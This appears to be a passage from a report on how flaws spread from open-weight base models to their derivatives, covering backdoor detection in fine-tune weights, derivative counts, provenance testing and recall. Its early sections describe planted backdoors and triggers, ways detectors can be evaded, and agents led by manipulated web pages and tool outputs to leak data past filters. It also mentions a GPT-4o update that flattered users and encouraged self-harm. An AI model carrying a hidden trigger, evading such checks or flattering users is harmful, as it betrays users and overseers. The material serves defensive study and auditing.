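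Two papers from November 2026 describe ways to look for backdoors in the weight differences without waiting for a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the main directions of change into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. If a backdoor makes a model bring up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list. They compared several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, and the best one put a word that named the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

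Petrowitsch and colleagues scored the lists of candidate triggers by looking for a word chosen in advance, which a real auditor wouldn't have. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. One method meant to find the trigger ranked it as high in a control model, where it did nothing harmful, as in the backdoored model. An auditor would therefore have to test each candidate before concluding that it triggers a backdoor. No single method withstood both of the evasions the researchers tried. They state that they assume the base model was harmless to begin with.

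Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger itself and never runs the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the weight changes act on each vocabulary entry. Two harmless fine-tunes of one base produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so a high score alone means little. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with about five clean fine-tunes:

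z = (suspect's score − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z of 49,152 entries. An attacker who knew how the method worked could defeat it.

If the base contains the backdoor, the supposedly clean fine-tunes contain it too, so neither the subtraction nor the comparison makes the trigger stand out. Finding the trace would not be enough to remove the backdoor either. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the attack still worked 97% of the time. Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion weights, and Kimi K2.5 is far larger than that.

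### Defenses that need no clean reference

A developer who has only the suspicious base model has fewer options. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying their method to a single model's weights, without subtracting another model's. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and the developer would not know in advance which to expect.

Other methods run the model and search for inputs that make it misbehave. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that many of these require the searcher to know the harmful output or list the possible ones. Khilar cites a scanner that found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms, but also a public competition in which attempts to recover triggers did about as well as guessing random sentences. TrojAI, a US research program on backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when reference models are available, and much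 worse on large, complex ones.

No scanner is guaranteed to find every backdoor. Khilar summarizes mathematical proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test of the weights will detect. The proofs apply to an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Backdoors planted by training on malicious examples may be easier to detect, and at least one researcher has argued that they can always be reconstructed.

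A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. After installing their known backdoor, Huang and colleagues trained the model to ignore the known trigger. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse. They also examined one model's internal activity and still found traces of the old trigger after the harmful action had stopped. The tests used one 8-billion-weight model and one set of agent tasks, so the method needs trials on other models before a developer could rely on it.

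Filters that inspect an agent's inputs and actions did little to stop attacks in Boisvert and colleagues' tests. In one experiment, manipulated web pages and tool outputs had led to malicious training data. Attack success for customer service stayed at 100% with either of two filters. For browsing, it was 92% without a filter, 85% with one and 93% with the other. The leaks looked like ordinary tool use, and it is hard to judge whether tool use is malicious without knowing what the agent should be doing. The fixed limits on files and network addresses described earlier don't depend on that judgment.

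### Evidence from released models

No one has publicly demonstrated a planted backdoor in a major released base model, and Semafor reported in July 2026 that there was no solid evidence of one. The Qwen3.8 requests that Cohere described later that year have no clear trigger. Booz Allen found that Qwen wrote less secure code for the US government, which looks more like a backdoor because the behavior depends on particular words in the prompt. But a bias from pretraining could produce the same pattern, so the finding does not show that anyone planted the behavior.

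Researchers planted the backdoors in all the studies above for testing. The experiments show that a backdoor can survive a developer's training, sometimes almost intact, but they don't measure how often suppliers plant one. No supplier is known to have done so, but that is only weak reassurance, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger and comparing a fine-tuned model with its base won't reveal a backdoor that both share. A convincing demonstration that a supplier planted a backdoor would need a trigger that reliably switches the behavior on, similar prompts that don't, and some evidence of intent, such as the training data or an account from someone who worked on the model.

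## How many derivatives exist and how many are used

The harm from an inherited flaw depends partly on how many models descend from the faulty one and how many people use them. Alibaba's Qwen has the largest known family of derivatives. In August 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day, in a report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. It counted 82,506 derivatives of Google's models in the same report. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives in an emailed statement that month, according to Rai in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026).

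The two organizations' counts had differed before. In November 2025, the World Internet Conference (2025) published an entry for Alibaba Cloud claiming over 170,000 derivatives. Four months later, Hugging Face (2026) put the number at more than 113,000. Its count passed 170,000 only in its report of November 30, 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

| Date | Qwen derivatives | Source of the count |
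|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 170,000 | Alibaba Cloud |
| March 2026 | over 113,000 | Hugging Face |
| March 2026 | over 200,000 | Hugging Face, all models tagged "Qwen" |
| August 2026 | 151,448 | Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | over 300,000 | Alibaba |
| November 2026 | over 170,000 | Hugging Face |

Hugging Face's later figures are consistent with each other. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, the August total would have reached 170,900 to 174,100 by the end of November.

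Alibaba's August figure is about twice Hugging Face's, which may be because Alibaba includes other websites. eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* explains that Alibaba's download figure covers several platforms, while Hugging Face's covers only its own. Alibaba also runs a rival site, ModelScope. A looser definition of a derivative could raise the total by a similar amount. In March, Hugging Face's count rose by a factor of about 1.8 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

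### What the counts include

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to report which model theirs was made from. They can name a base model in a field on the new model's page and mark the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge. Each upload gets its own page, called a repository, and each repository counts once, whether it holds a medical model that a hospital uses every day or a student's abandoned experiment.

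Many of these repositories contain no new training. Hugging Face found 28,531 Qwen models converted to GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, according to a summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54 of them. If the derivative count includes all the conversions, they make up about 19% of it.

The count can also be too low. Unsloth, which repackages other companies' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. A developer who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name that copy as the base, so the result may not count as a Qwen derivative. Companies that fine-tune a model on their own servers and sell only access to it need not upload anything, as Cursor showed with Composer 2. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Hugging Face's download figures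 also leave out private deployments, use through paid interfaces and models distributed elsewhere.

### Family trees of models

Developers can start from the original model or from one another's versions, and a count of derivatives doesn't distinguish the two. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships for all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They collected each model's metadata, a short structured record of its license, languages, task and declared base model. They also collected model cards, the pages where developers describe their models, but about a third of the models had none.

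They then linked each model to the one its uploader had named as its parent. The resulting family trees vary widely in size and shape. In some, hundreds of models descend directly from one original, while others span many generations. A merged model has two or more parents, so a family that includes merges is a network rather than a tree.

One of their examples is the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. It contains 147 models over five generations, counting IBM's original. Eighteen descend directly from the original, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized versions. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes. If IBM found a fault in Granite 3.1 and warned only the developers who had named it as their base, the warning would miss the makers of those 128 models, which are 88% of the derivatives.

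Granite's family shows that a few intermediate models can pass a base model's weights to most of its descendants, though it is only one case and the larger families can look quite different. If the maker of one of those two fine-tunes had removed a fault, many later models could have avoided it. Those models could also have inherited any fault the fine-tuning added.

Laufer and colleagues also studied how models' metadata changes from parent to child, treating it as a kind of DNA. They compared pairs of models by the terms in their metadata, giving more weight to rare terms. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more similar in metadata than a parent and its child, which would be surprising if the changes were random.

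The reason is that developers tend to make the same changes. Suppose a base model lists ten languages and has a restrictive license, and two developers independently fine-tune it for English and choose a permissive license. The two derivatives now match each other on both traits and differ from their parent on both. Laufer and colleagues found three such trends across the site:

- Licenses become less restrictive, sometimes in ways that depart from the terms of the original.
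- Models that support many languages give way to models listed as English-only.
- Model cards get shorter, and more of them use templates or automatically generated text.

These traits are labels that people attach to a model, and the study did not test how the models behave. A derivative labeled English-only may still answer in Chinese, with whatever bias its base model had in Chinese. The trend toward shorter model cards matters more for inherited flaws, because a derivative can inherit a fault without the warning about it. A base model's maker may describe a known fault on the model's card, but fine-tuning doesn't copy that text to the derivative's card, and a developer who writes a shorter card may leave it out.

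### Which base models developers choose

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the most careful figures on current choices. It covers about 1,500 leading open language models and leaves out other types, such as image generators. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative only if one of these 1,500 is listed as its base and it has been downloaded more than five times. They exclude GGUF files and similar conversions for home computers, which would inflate the number of fine-tunes.

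By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Chinese models together had 70% in February 2026, so DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese developers shared about one percentage point. In a separate Stanford analysis, 63% of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 had a Chinese base, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

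The filter removes many unused uploads, but a model needs only six downloads to pass it, and a developer could reach that number by testing the model. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that spam got through in June 2024 and distorted that month's shares. Their work supports a campaign for more American investment in open models, and China's lead strengthens the case for that investment. However, their method and list of models are public, and Stanford's result is consistent with theirs.

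Qwen models account for a large share of new derivatives, but these may inherit different faults because their base models differ in age, size and training. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, or about one for every 330 derivatives on Hugging Face. The unrequested connections to Alibaba's server, for example, appeared in Qwen3.8 models but not in the older ones tested, and even the tokenizer has changed between generations. A particular fault therefore affects only the models that descend from the versions that have it, which may be a small part of the family.

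### Most models have few downloads

Downloads on Hugging Face are extremely uneven. In August 2026, 85.6% of the site's models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. An average repository in that top 1.5% had about 8,100 times as many downloads as an average repository in the rest:

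(99.2 / 1.5) / (0.8 / 98.5) ≈ 8,100

Hugging Face's March report described the same pattern with different numbers. It said about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads and the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Growth in the number of models can't explain the jump from half to 85.6%. The site had 2.43 million models in January and 2.96 million in August, so even if every added model had fewer than 200 downloads, the share would have reached only about 59%. Hugging Face must have counted models or downloads differently in the two reports. Both reports leave little doubt that most uploads get almost no use through the site.

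The most downloaded models are often old and small. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search text by meaning, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the seven months that Hugging Face measured, years after its release. No model published in 2026 reached the top 25. TheCUBE Research attributes the downloads of such models to software that already has them built in. If so, critics of open release are right that many users keep old versions for a long time, at least when the model is a small component that works well enough.

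All-MiniLM-L6-v2 is itself a derivative, because its makers fine-tuned it from an earlier pretrained model. Downloads are concentrated in a few models, so a typical derivative is unimportant, but a very few may have more users than the models they came from.

### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face counts a download when a computer requests certain files from a model's repository. The count includes repeated requests from the same user and from automated systems, as Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. If a software company tests its product 1,000 times a day and each test fetches a small model, that adds 365,000 downloads a year, even though no customer ever uses the model. A cloud company, however, may download a large model once, keep a copy on its own servers and use it to answer millions of people.

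This makes small models look more important than they are. Among repositories that state a size, models with fewer than one billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. Lambert and Brand get a less extreme result because they leave out specialized components such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but models with fewer than 10 billion weights still account for about 75% of the downloads they track.

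Open models rank differently when measured by how much text they process. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to companies hosting models, reports how many tokens its ten most-used open models handle each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of this traffic, Xiaomi had 27.2%, and Meta had none. Qwen, which dominates both downloads and derivatives, did not lead. This data is also partial, because it excludes less-used models and requests made outside OpenRouter.

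### How many Qwen derivatives matter

Applying the August pattern to Qwen gives a rough number of derivatives that get substantial use. If 1.5% of them account for nearly all the downloads, as on the whole site, the number is

151,448 × 0.015 ≈ 2,300

This estimate assumes that downloads are spread among Qwen's derivatives in the same way as among all models on Hugging Face, so it may be too high or too low. The site's most popular repositories include many original models, which benefit from their makers' reputations. If a Qwen derivative is only half as likely as an average repository to be in the top group, about 1,100 are in it. But Qwen is the most popular base, and people often download a compressed version instead of the original. If its derivatives are twice as likely as average to be there, the number is about 4,500.

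The result also depends on what counts as substantial use. Across the whole site, 14.4% of models have at least 200 lifetime downloads. If the same share held for Qwen's derivatives, about 21,800 of them would reach that number. But download counts don't measure how many people a model serves, so one with 200 downloads might serve nobody or an entire hospital.

Newer derivatives have also had less time to collect downloads. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, between 25% and 29% of the August total appeared in the first seven months of 2026. Some of these may become popular later, but according to Hugging Face's March report, people stay engaged with an open model for an average of only about six weeks after its release.

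Private derivatives are a bigger problem for the estimate. They have no repository or download count, so they aren't among the 151,448 or the 2,300 calculated from it. The 2,300 is therefore an estimate of only the derivatives in substantial use that a researcher could find on Hugging Face, which excludes products like Composer 2.

### Products built on open models

One private derivative can reach more people than thousands of public ones. Like Cursor, Uber and Airbnb have confirmed which open model they use. Uber's engineers have described fine-tuning a Qwen model for search in Uber Eats, its food-delivery service. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Both companies have many millions of customers, although neither statement shows how many of them see the model's output.

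Airbnb may not be using a derivative, since a company can run Qwen exactly as Alibaba released it and change only the instructions. This matters because an unmodified copy certainly has all the flaws of the original. The product also affects which flaws show up. A search system that only ranks restaurants has little chance to show a political bias, but it could fail to find a dish whose name contains an under-trained token.

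Public institutions also build on these models. AI Singapore, a national research program, has released a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, with Qwen as the declared base. Outsiders identified the base of Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese model. Other developers in the region may build on models like these, think of them as Singaporean or Japanese, and not look for faults known from a Chinese model.

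These examples cannot show how common the practice is, because companies have little reason to announce which model they started from. Hugging Face's March report says over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on its site. It also says Thinking Machines, an American AI company, offered only open-weights models in Tinker, its fine-tuning service. Each customer of such a service can produce a derivative that never appears in a public count.

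### Direct copies and derivatives in the footprint

A model's footprint is all the copies and derivatives in use, together with what they have access to. Qwen's consists mostly of the original weights on people's own machines and on cloud servers, compressed versions, a few thousand popular derivatives, and an unknown number of private products. The roughly 150,000 other public derivatives add little to it.

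Unmodified copies probably make up most of the downloads. Hugging Face recorded 2,045 million Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about a third fewer than the 3 billion that Alibaba claimed for six months. Hugging Face's figure appears to cover Alibaba's own repositories, because it is compared with totals for other makers. The estimated 2,300 popular derivatives would have needed an average of nearly 900,000 downloads each to match that total over the same period. That seems unlikely, since all of Moonshot's models together had about 37 million.

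The balance may be closer across Hugging Face as a whole. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. According to Hugging Face's presentation of the data, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and much of their output is quantized versions.

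Most of the measurable footprint therefore consists of weights that nobody has retrained since their release. These copies still have the original flaws unless compression happened to alter them, so the evidence on whether flaws survive fine-tuning hardly matters for these copies. That evidence matters most for popular fine-tunes and private products, where a single model may serve millions of people or have access to a company's files and customer accounts.

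## Finding out which base a model came from

Even a single organization may need to trace its models to their base. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a case in which an audit finds a problem with a base model, and the organization has to work out which of its own models came from it so that it can withdraw, retrain or protect them. If it misses one, that model stays in use with the fault. It may also retrain a sound product that it has wrongly matched to the base.

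### What developers declare

The easiest evidence to get is the base model that the developer names on Hugging Face. If the developer doesn't name one, the family trees that Laufer and colleagues built show no link between the model and its base.

The model card may not identify the base model, since the median card has only about 238 words. A change of license can also hide a model's ancestry. Laufer and colleagues found that models under Meta's Llama 3 license tend to come earlier in model family trees than models under Apache 2.0, a permissive license. Meta's license requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama 3" at the start of its name. A developer who relabels the derivative as Apache 2.0 removes the instruction that would have shown later users its origin.

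### How users identified the base of Rakuten AI 3.0

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on March 17, 2026, and promoted it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) said GENIAC, a government program, had paid part of the training cost. On the model's Hugging Face page, Rakuten (2026) credits "the best from the open-source community" but names no base model. In its first announcement, Rakuten (2025) had referred more specifically to "the best models" from that community.

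The model's answers made users suspect it had a Chinese base. According to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, relaying a report from the Chinese site Guancha, the model was asked about islands that both China and Japan claim, and it described both countries' claims. It also listed Japanese war crimes. These answers are weak evidence of a Chinese base, since a model trained on a wide range of text might give them anyway.

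Users then opened the configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights. The technology site KOCPC quotes two entries from it, the model type "deepseek_v3" and the architecture "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". Rakuten had also left out DeepSeek's license file. It added a notice reading "Copyright (c) 2023 DeepSeek" after users pointed this out, according to World Journal.

A configuration file describes a model's layout but doesn't prove where its weights came from. Rakuten's file, for example, gives rows of 7,168 numbers, the same length as in Kimi K2.5, whose maker did its own pretraining. But the copyright notice and Rakuten's references to open-source models make it very likely that Rakuten's model descends from DeepSeek V3. Anyone with enough storage could check by comparing the published weights of those two models.

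Abeja, a Japanese lab that took part in GENIAC, also used a Chinese base, as Rakuten did. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Abeja built its model on Qwen.

Sakana AI, another Japanese company, offers three versions of its Namazu model, which are publicly known to be based on DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss 120B. Lautier's *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* reports that the DeepSeek base refused 72% of sensitive political questions and that Sakana's training reduced the refusal rate to almost zero. Users can therefore tell that a fault in DeepSeek V3.1 concerns only one version of Namazu.

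### Comparing weights

Anyone who has the weights of both models can compare them directly. One simple measure treats two matching matrices, W₁ and W₂, as long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos = (W₁ · W₂) / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

Two models trained separately from random starting weights should have a cosine near zero. For random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a typical value is about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Suppose instead that one model is a fine-tune of the other, and that fine-tuning made a change 5% as large as the original matrix and perpendicular to it. The cosine is then

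1 / √(1 + 0.05²) ≈ 0.999

If the change were as large as the original matrix, the cosine would still be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Even very heavy fine-tuning would therefore leave an obvious sign of the base.

A developer who wants to hide the base can defeat this simple comparison by shuffling the units inside a layer, which have no fixed order, and adjusting the next layer to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its matrices no longer line up with the base's. An examiner would have to match the model's units to the base's again before comparing the weights.

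### Telling a parent from its child

A high cosine shows that two models are related but not which came first, because the result is the same in either order. The order matters because a fault that first appears in a fine-tuned model passes to that model's descendants but not to its parent. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) determine the order using a third model from the same family, which they call a witness.

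Suppose two developers fine-tune a base P for different tasks, producing A and B. The two sets of changes are equally large and perpendicular. Measured from P, the directions to A and B are 90 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0. Measured from A, the directions to P and B are only 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.71, because both involve undoing A's training. To decide whether P or A is the parent, the test computes both cosines, using B as the witness, and picks the model from which the cosine is lower.

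The general formula for the cosine measured from A is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

where ρ is the cosine between the two sets of changes and λ is the size of A's changes divided by the size of B's. The cosine measured from P is simply ρ. The test gives the right answer as long as ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail when A has changed very little and the witness has changed a lot in a similar direction. With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.06, for example, the cosine from A is only 0.04, so the test would wrongly choose A as the parent.

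In real language models, the average cosine was 0.023 measured from the parent and 0.553 measured from the child. Li and colleagues tested 176 models in 16 families. With a single witness, they identified the parent correctly in 95.3% of decisions, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. A variant of the method also found the original base in all 16 families.

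Distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings was harder. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for the two kinds of pair, was 82.4%. An auditor who mistakes siblings for a parent and child could blame one model for a fault that the other acquired separately.

Li and colleagues checked their results against the base models that developers had declared on Hugging Face. A wrong declaration could make a correct result look like an error. The sample also leaves out models whose developers concealed the base, and these may be harder to trace.

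### Comparing outputs

Nikolić and colleagues developed a test for when an outsider can see only a model's answers. They give the same random, unfinished pieces of text to the model being tested and to possible base models, then count how often each base produces the same next token as the tested model. They avoid texts with an obvious continuation, because unrelated models would agree on those too.

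No fixed level of agreement proves descent, so the test also includes unrelated models of a similar kind as controls. The suspect has to agree with one candidate base significantly more often than with any other model in the test.

Suppose an examiner has 12 candidate bases and 9 controls and gives each model 1,000 prompts. The invented results are:

| Model | Same token as the suspect | p-value of the comparison with base A |
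|---|---|---|
| Base A | 412 | |
| Base B | 371 | 0.030 |
| Control C | 350 | 0.002 |
| The other 18 | under 300 | below 0.000001 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in A's favor if the two models' true rates of agreement with the suspect were equal. For A and B, the combined rate of agreement is 39.15%, which gives

z = (0.412 − 0.371) / √(2 × 0.3915 × 0.6085 / 1,000) ≈ 1.88

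This z corresponds to a p-value of 0.030.

The examiner needs a correction because more tests mean more chances of a false match. If the suspect came from none of the 12 candidates and the examiner tested each one separately at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false match could reach 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Nikolić and colleagues instead pick the closest model, compare it with all the others and apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/20, the next 0.05/19, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. Here the two largest p-values are 0.030 and 0.002, below their limits of 0.05 and 0.025, and the other 18 are far below theirs, so the test identifies A as the base.

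If control C had agreed with the suspect 370 times, its p-value would have been 0.027. That would be significant at the 5% level on its own, but it exceeds the corrected limit of 0.025, so the test would not identify a base.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections of Hugging Face models with a total of 483 derivatives. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90% to 95% of the matches they reported were correct (precision), and they found 80% to 90% of the true matches (recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect similarities between models that were not parent and child. When they chose prompts on which the possible bases disagreed, they got about the same accuracy with only 500.

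The result depends heavily on the control models. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. Two medical models may agree because both learned medical language, so estimating how much agreement to expect requires another medical model as a control.

When Li and colleagues ran the test on their own 176 models, it found 146 of 160 true matches and gave one false match in 2,400 unrelated pairs. Its precision was higher than in the original study, though the models came from only 16 well-defined families.

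### Finding several ancestors at once

Picking a single candidate doesn't work well for a model with several ancestors, such as a fine-tune of a fine-tune. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, produce a list instead. They measure the distance between the suspect model's answers and each candidate's, then test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. For this test, they shuffle each prompt's distances among the candidates 1,000 times and count how often a shuffle gives a result as extreme as the real one. If the real result is significant, they move the closest candidate to the list and repeat the test on the rest.

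In tests with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the list included both ancestors 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average. Qiu and colleagues also prove that, in the limit as the number of prompts grows, the list will include every true ancestor with at least 95% probability. Their main experiments used 100,000 prompts. With fewer, the probability could be below 95%.

The guarantee also applies only to ancestors among the candidates. If an examiner leaves out DeepSeek V3, the method can't name it, however many prompts the examiner uses. A high p-value may just mean that the examiner used too few prompts or left out the real base. In a dispute, it would therefore be weak evidence that a company's model is not a copy, although Qiu and colleagues suggest that it could help show this.

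### Heavy fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Heavy fine-tuning makes the output test less sensitive because the derivative's answers become less like its parent's. In the two collections that Nikolić and colleagues tested, the true parent was the closest model in 93% and 89% of cases. In the rest, some other model was closer, so extra prompts would probably not help. All the models had 4 billion weights or fewer. These error rates may not hold for a product like Composer 2, which is far larger and whose further training used about three times as much computation as training its base, Kimi K2.5.

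Distance in the family tree has a similar effect. Qiu and colleagues found that a grandparent leaves a weaker signal than a parent.

Merging reduces accuracy much less if both models come from the same base. Using one witness, Li and colleagues correctly identified such merges as descendants of their shared base in 96% to 97% of decisions. Their method does not identify which two models were merged, and they make no claim about merges of models from different families. An auditor could therefore learn that a merged model descends from Llama without learning which fine-tuned model a flaw came from.

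A weight comparison should identify Llama as the base of DeepSeek's distilled R1-70B, but it would miss the teacher, DeepSeek's larger R1 model. An output test might detect the teacher's influence, but if the two models' outputs were very similar, a reader could wrongly conclude that the models share weights.

### Component lists and signatures

Software companies use lists of components, or software bills of materials, to find which products contain a faulty part. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and data. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record a model's name, version, supplier, license, training data and the models it was derived from. They can also hold a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

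In model signing, the publisher signs a list of the same hashes with a private digital key, so that users can check who signed the files and whether anyone has changed them since. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A signature on Rakuten's model would have proved that Rakuten published the files, but it would have been valid whether or not they included DeepSeek's name.

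Developers have only a limited legal duty to supply such information. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Free open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they pose a "systemic risk" under the Act.

Under European Commission guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model normally takes on a maker's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Composer 2 would exceed that threshold, but Nous's retraining of Qwen almost certainly would not, because it used a tiny fraction of the tokens in Alibaba's pretraining.

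Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require bills of materials for most products with digital components from December 2027. The list only has to cover the top-level components, so a company could name the model in its product and leave out that model's base. The manufacturer also doesn't have to publish the list. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

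An otherwise accurate list of the models in a product can be useless for tracing a flaw if one model's base is missing. For example, the Hugging Face page *RakutenAI 3.0 NVFP4* describes a four-bit copy of Rakuten's model. Suppose a software company builds this copy into a product and correctly lists it as a compressed version of Rakuten AI 3.0. If someone then finds a fault in DeepSeek V3, a customer who searches the list for "DeepSeek" may find nothing, because Rakuten's own page doesn't name a base.

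The risk grows with each generation. If 90% of developers declare their base, and they do so independently, the chance that a model four steps from the original has a complete record is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A provenance test can sometimes show that one model was derived from another when this is undocumented, but only if someone suspects the omission and has access to both models.

### Public hubs, paid interfaces and private systems

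Tracing a model to its base is easiest on a public hub, where anyone can examine the files. Matching file hashes identify exact copies even under new names, which helps because much of a base model's spread is through unmodified copies. Compressing or retraining a model changes the hashes, so an auditor then has to compare weights or outputs.

Checking a whole hub would still produce many false matches. Hugging Face had 2.96 million models in August 2026, and if the rate of one in 2,400 held for them, testing them all against a single base would give about 1,200 false matches. The real number of tests would be smaller because many of those models don't generate text. An auditor could check the matches by comparing weights, since the files are public.

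When a suspect model is available only through a paid interface, the auditor sees just its answers but can still examine an open base in full. *Stemma* (2026) uses the base's exact next-token probabilities to design the test and needs only text from the suspect. It assumes that the provider doesn't know which prompts the auditor will use. Nikolić and colleagues likewise evaluated their method against developers who were not trying to evade it. A provider who wanted to hide the base could alter some of the answers, and hidden instructions added to every request might change them even if the provider wasn't trying to hide anything.

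Outsiders usually can't see the weights or the answers of a private system, such as a bank's internal assistant. The bank can run any of these tests if it holds the weights, but if it bought the system from a vendor, it may have to rely on the vendor's word. The base model's maker can publish a warning, but it has no list of the private systems that use its weights, so it can't contact their operators directly.

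## Withdrawing or repairing a flawed model after release

The maker of a faulty base model still controls some copies and can publish a correction for the others. How much this achieves depends on what people mean by "recall". The word covers four aims, and a maker may achieve one of them and fail at the rest:

- Stopping new downloads keeps the number of copies from growing.
- Warning holders lets the people who already have a copy decide what to do about it.
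- Replacing copies puts a corrected model where the faulty one was.
- Ending use means that nobody runs the faulty model any longer.

The maker's options also depend on where a copy is stored. A hub copy is a file on a public site such as Hugging Face. In a hosted service, customers send requests to a model on a company's servers and never receive the weights. A private copy is on the holder's own machines.

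| Aim | Hub copy | Hosted service | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new downloads | The uploader or the hub can delete the file | Customers never download the weights | The holder can go on sharing the file |
| Warn holders | A notice on the model's page reaches people who return to it | The host can write to its customers | Only a public announcement can reach an unknown holder |
| Replace copies | The maker can upload a corrected version to its own page | The host can switch every customer at once | The holder has to install the new version |
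| End use | Deleting the file doesn't affect copies people already have | The host can shut the model down | Only the holder can stop |

The provider of a closed model runs every copy of it, so it can replace the model and end its use in one step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weights model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

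A company that hosts a fine-tuned model can also replace it for all its customers. If someone found a serious fault in Kimi K2.5, Cursor could replace Composer 2, which is built on it, but Moonshot could not do this for Cursor. Even a company that keeps its model's weights private can't correct models that other developers have trained on its model's answers.

Stopping downloads can still reduce harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* accepts that nobody can roll back an open release, but says that halting downloads slows a model's spread and that a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. GitHub, a site for sharing code, said in its comments to NTIA that even public files are obscure by default and that people find them mainly through large platforms. Most developers won't look for a file that survives only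 on BitTorrent, though anyone who does can still get it.

If interest in an open model usually lasts about six weeks, as Hugging Face found, deleting a typical model after three months prevents few downloads. Deleting a small component that software keeps downloading for years would prevent more.

### Three earlier withdrawals

Meta announced its first LLaMA model in February 2023 and let only approved researchers download the weights. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to remove copies, but people could still share the file directly.

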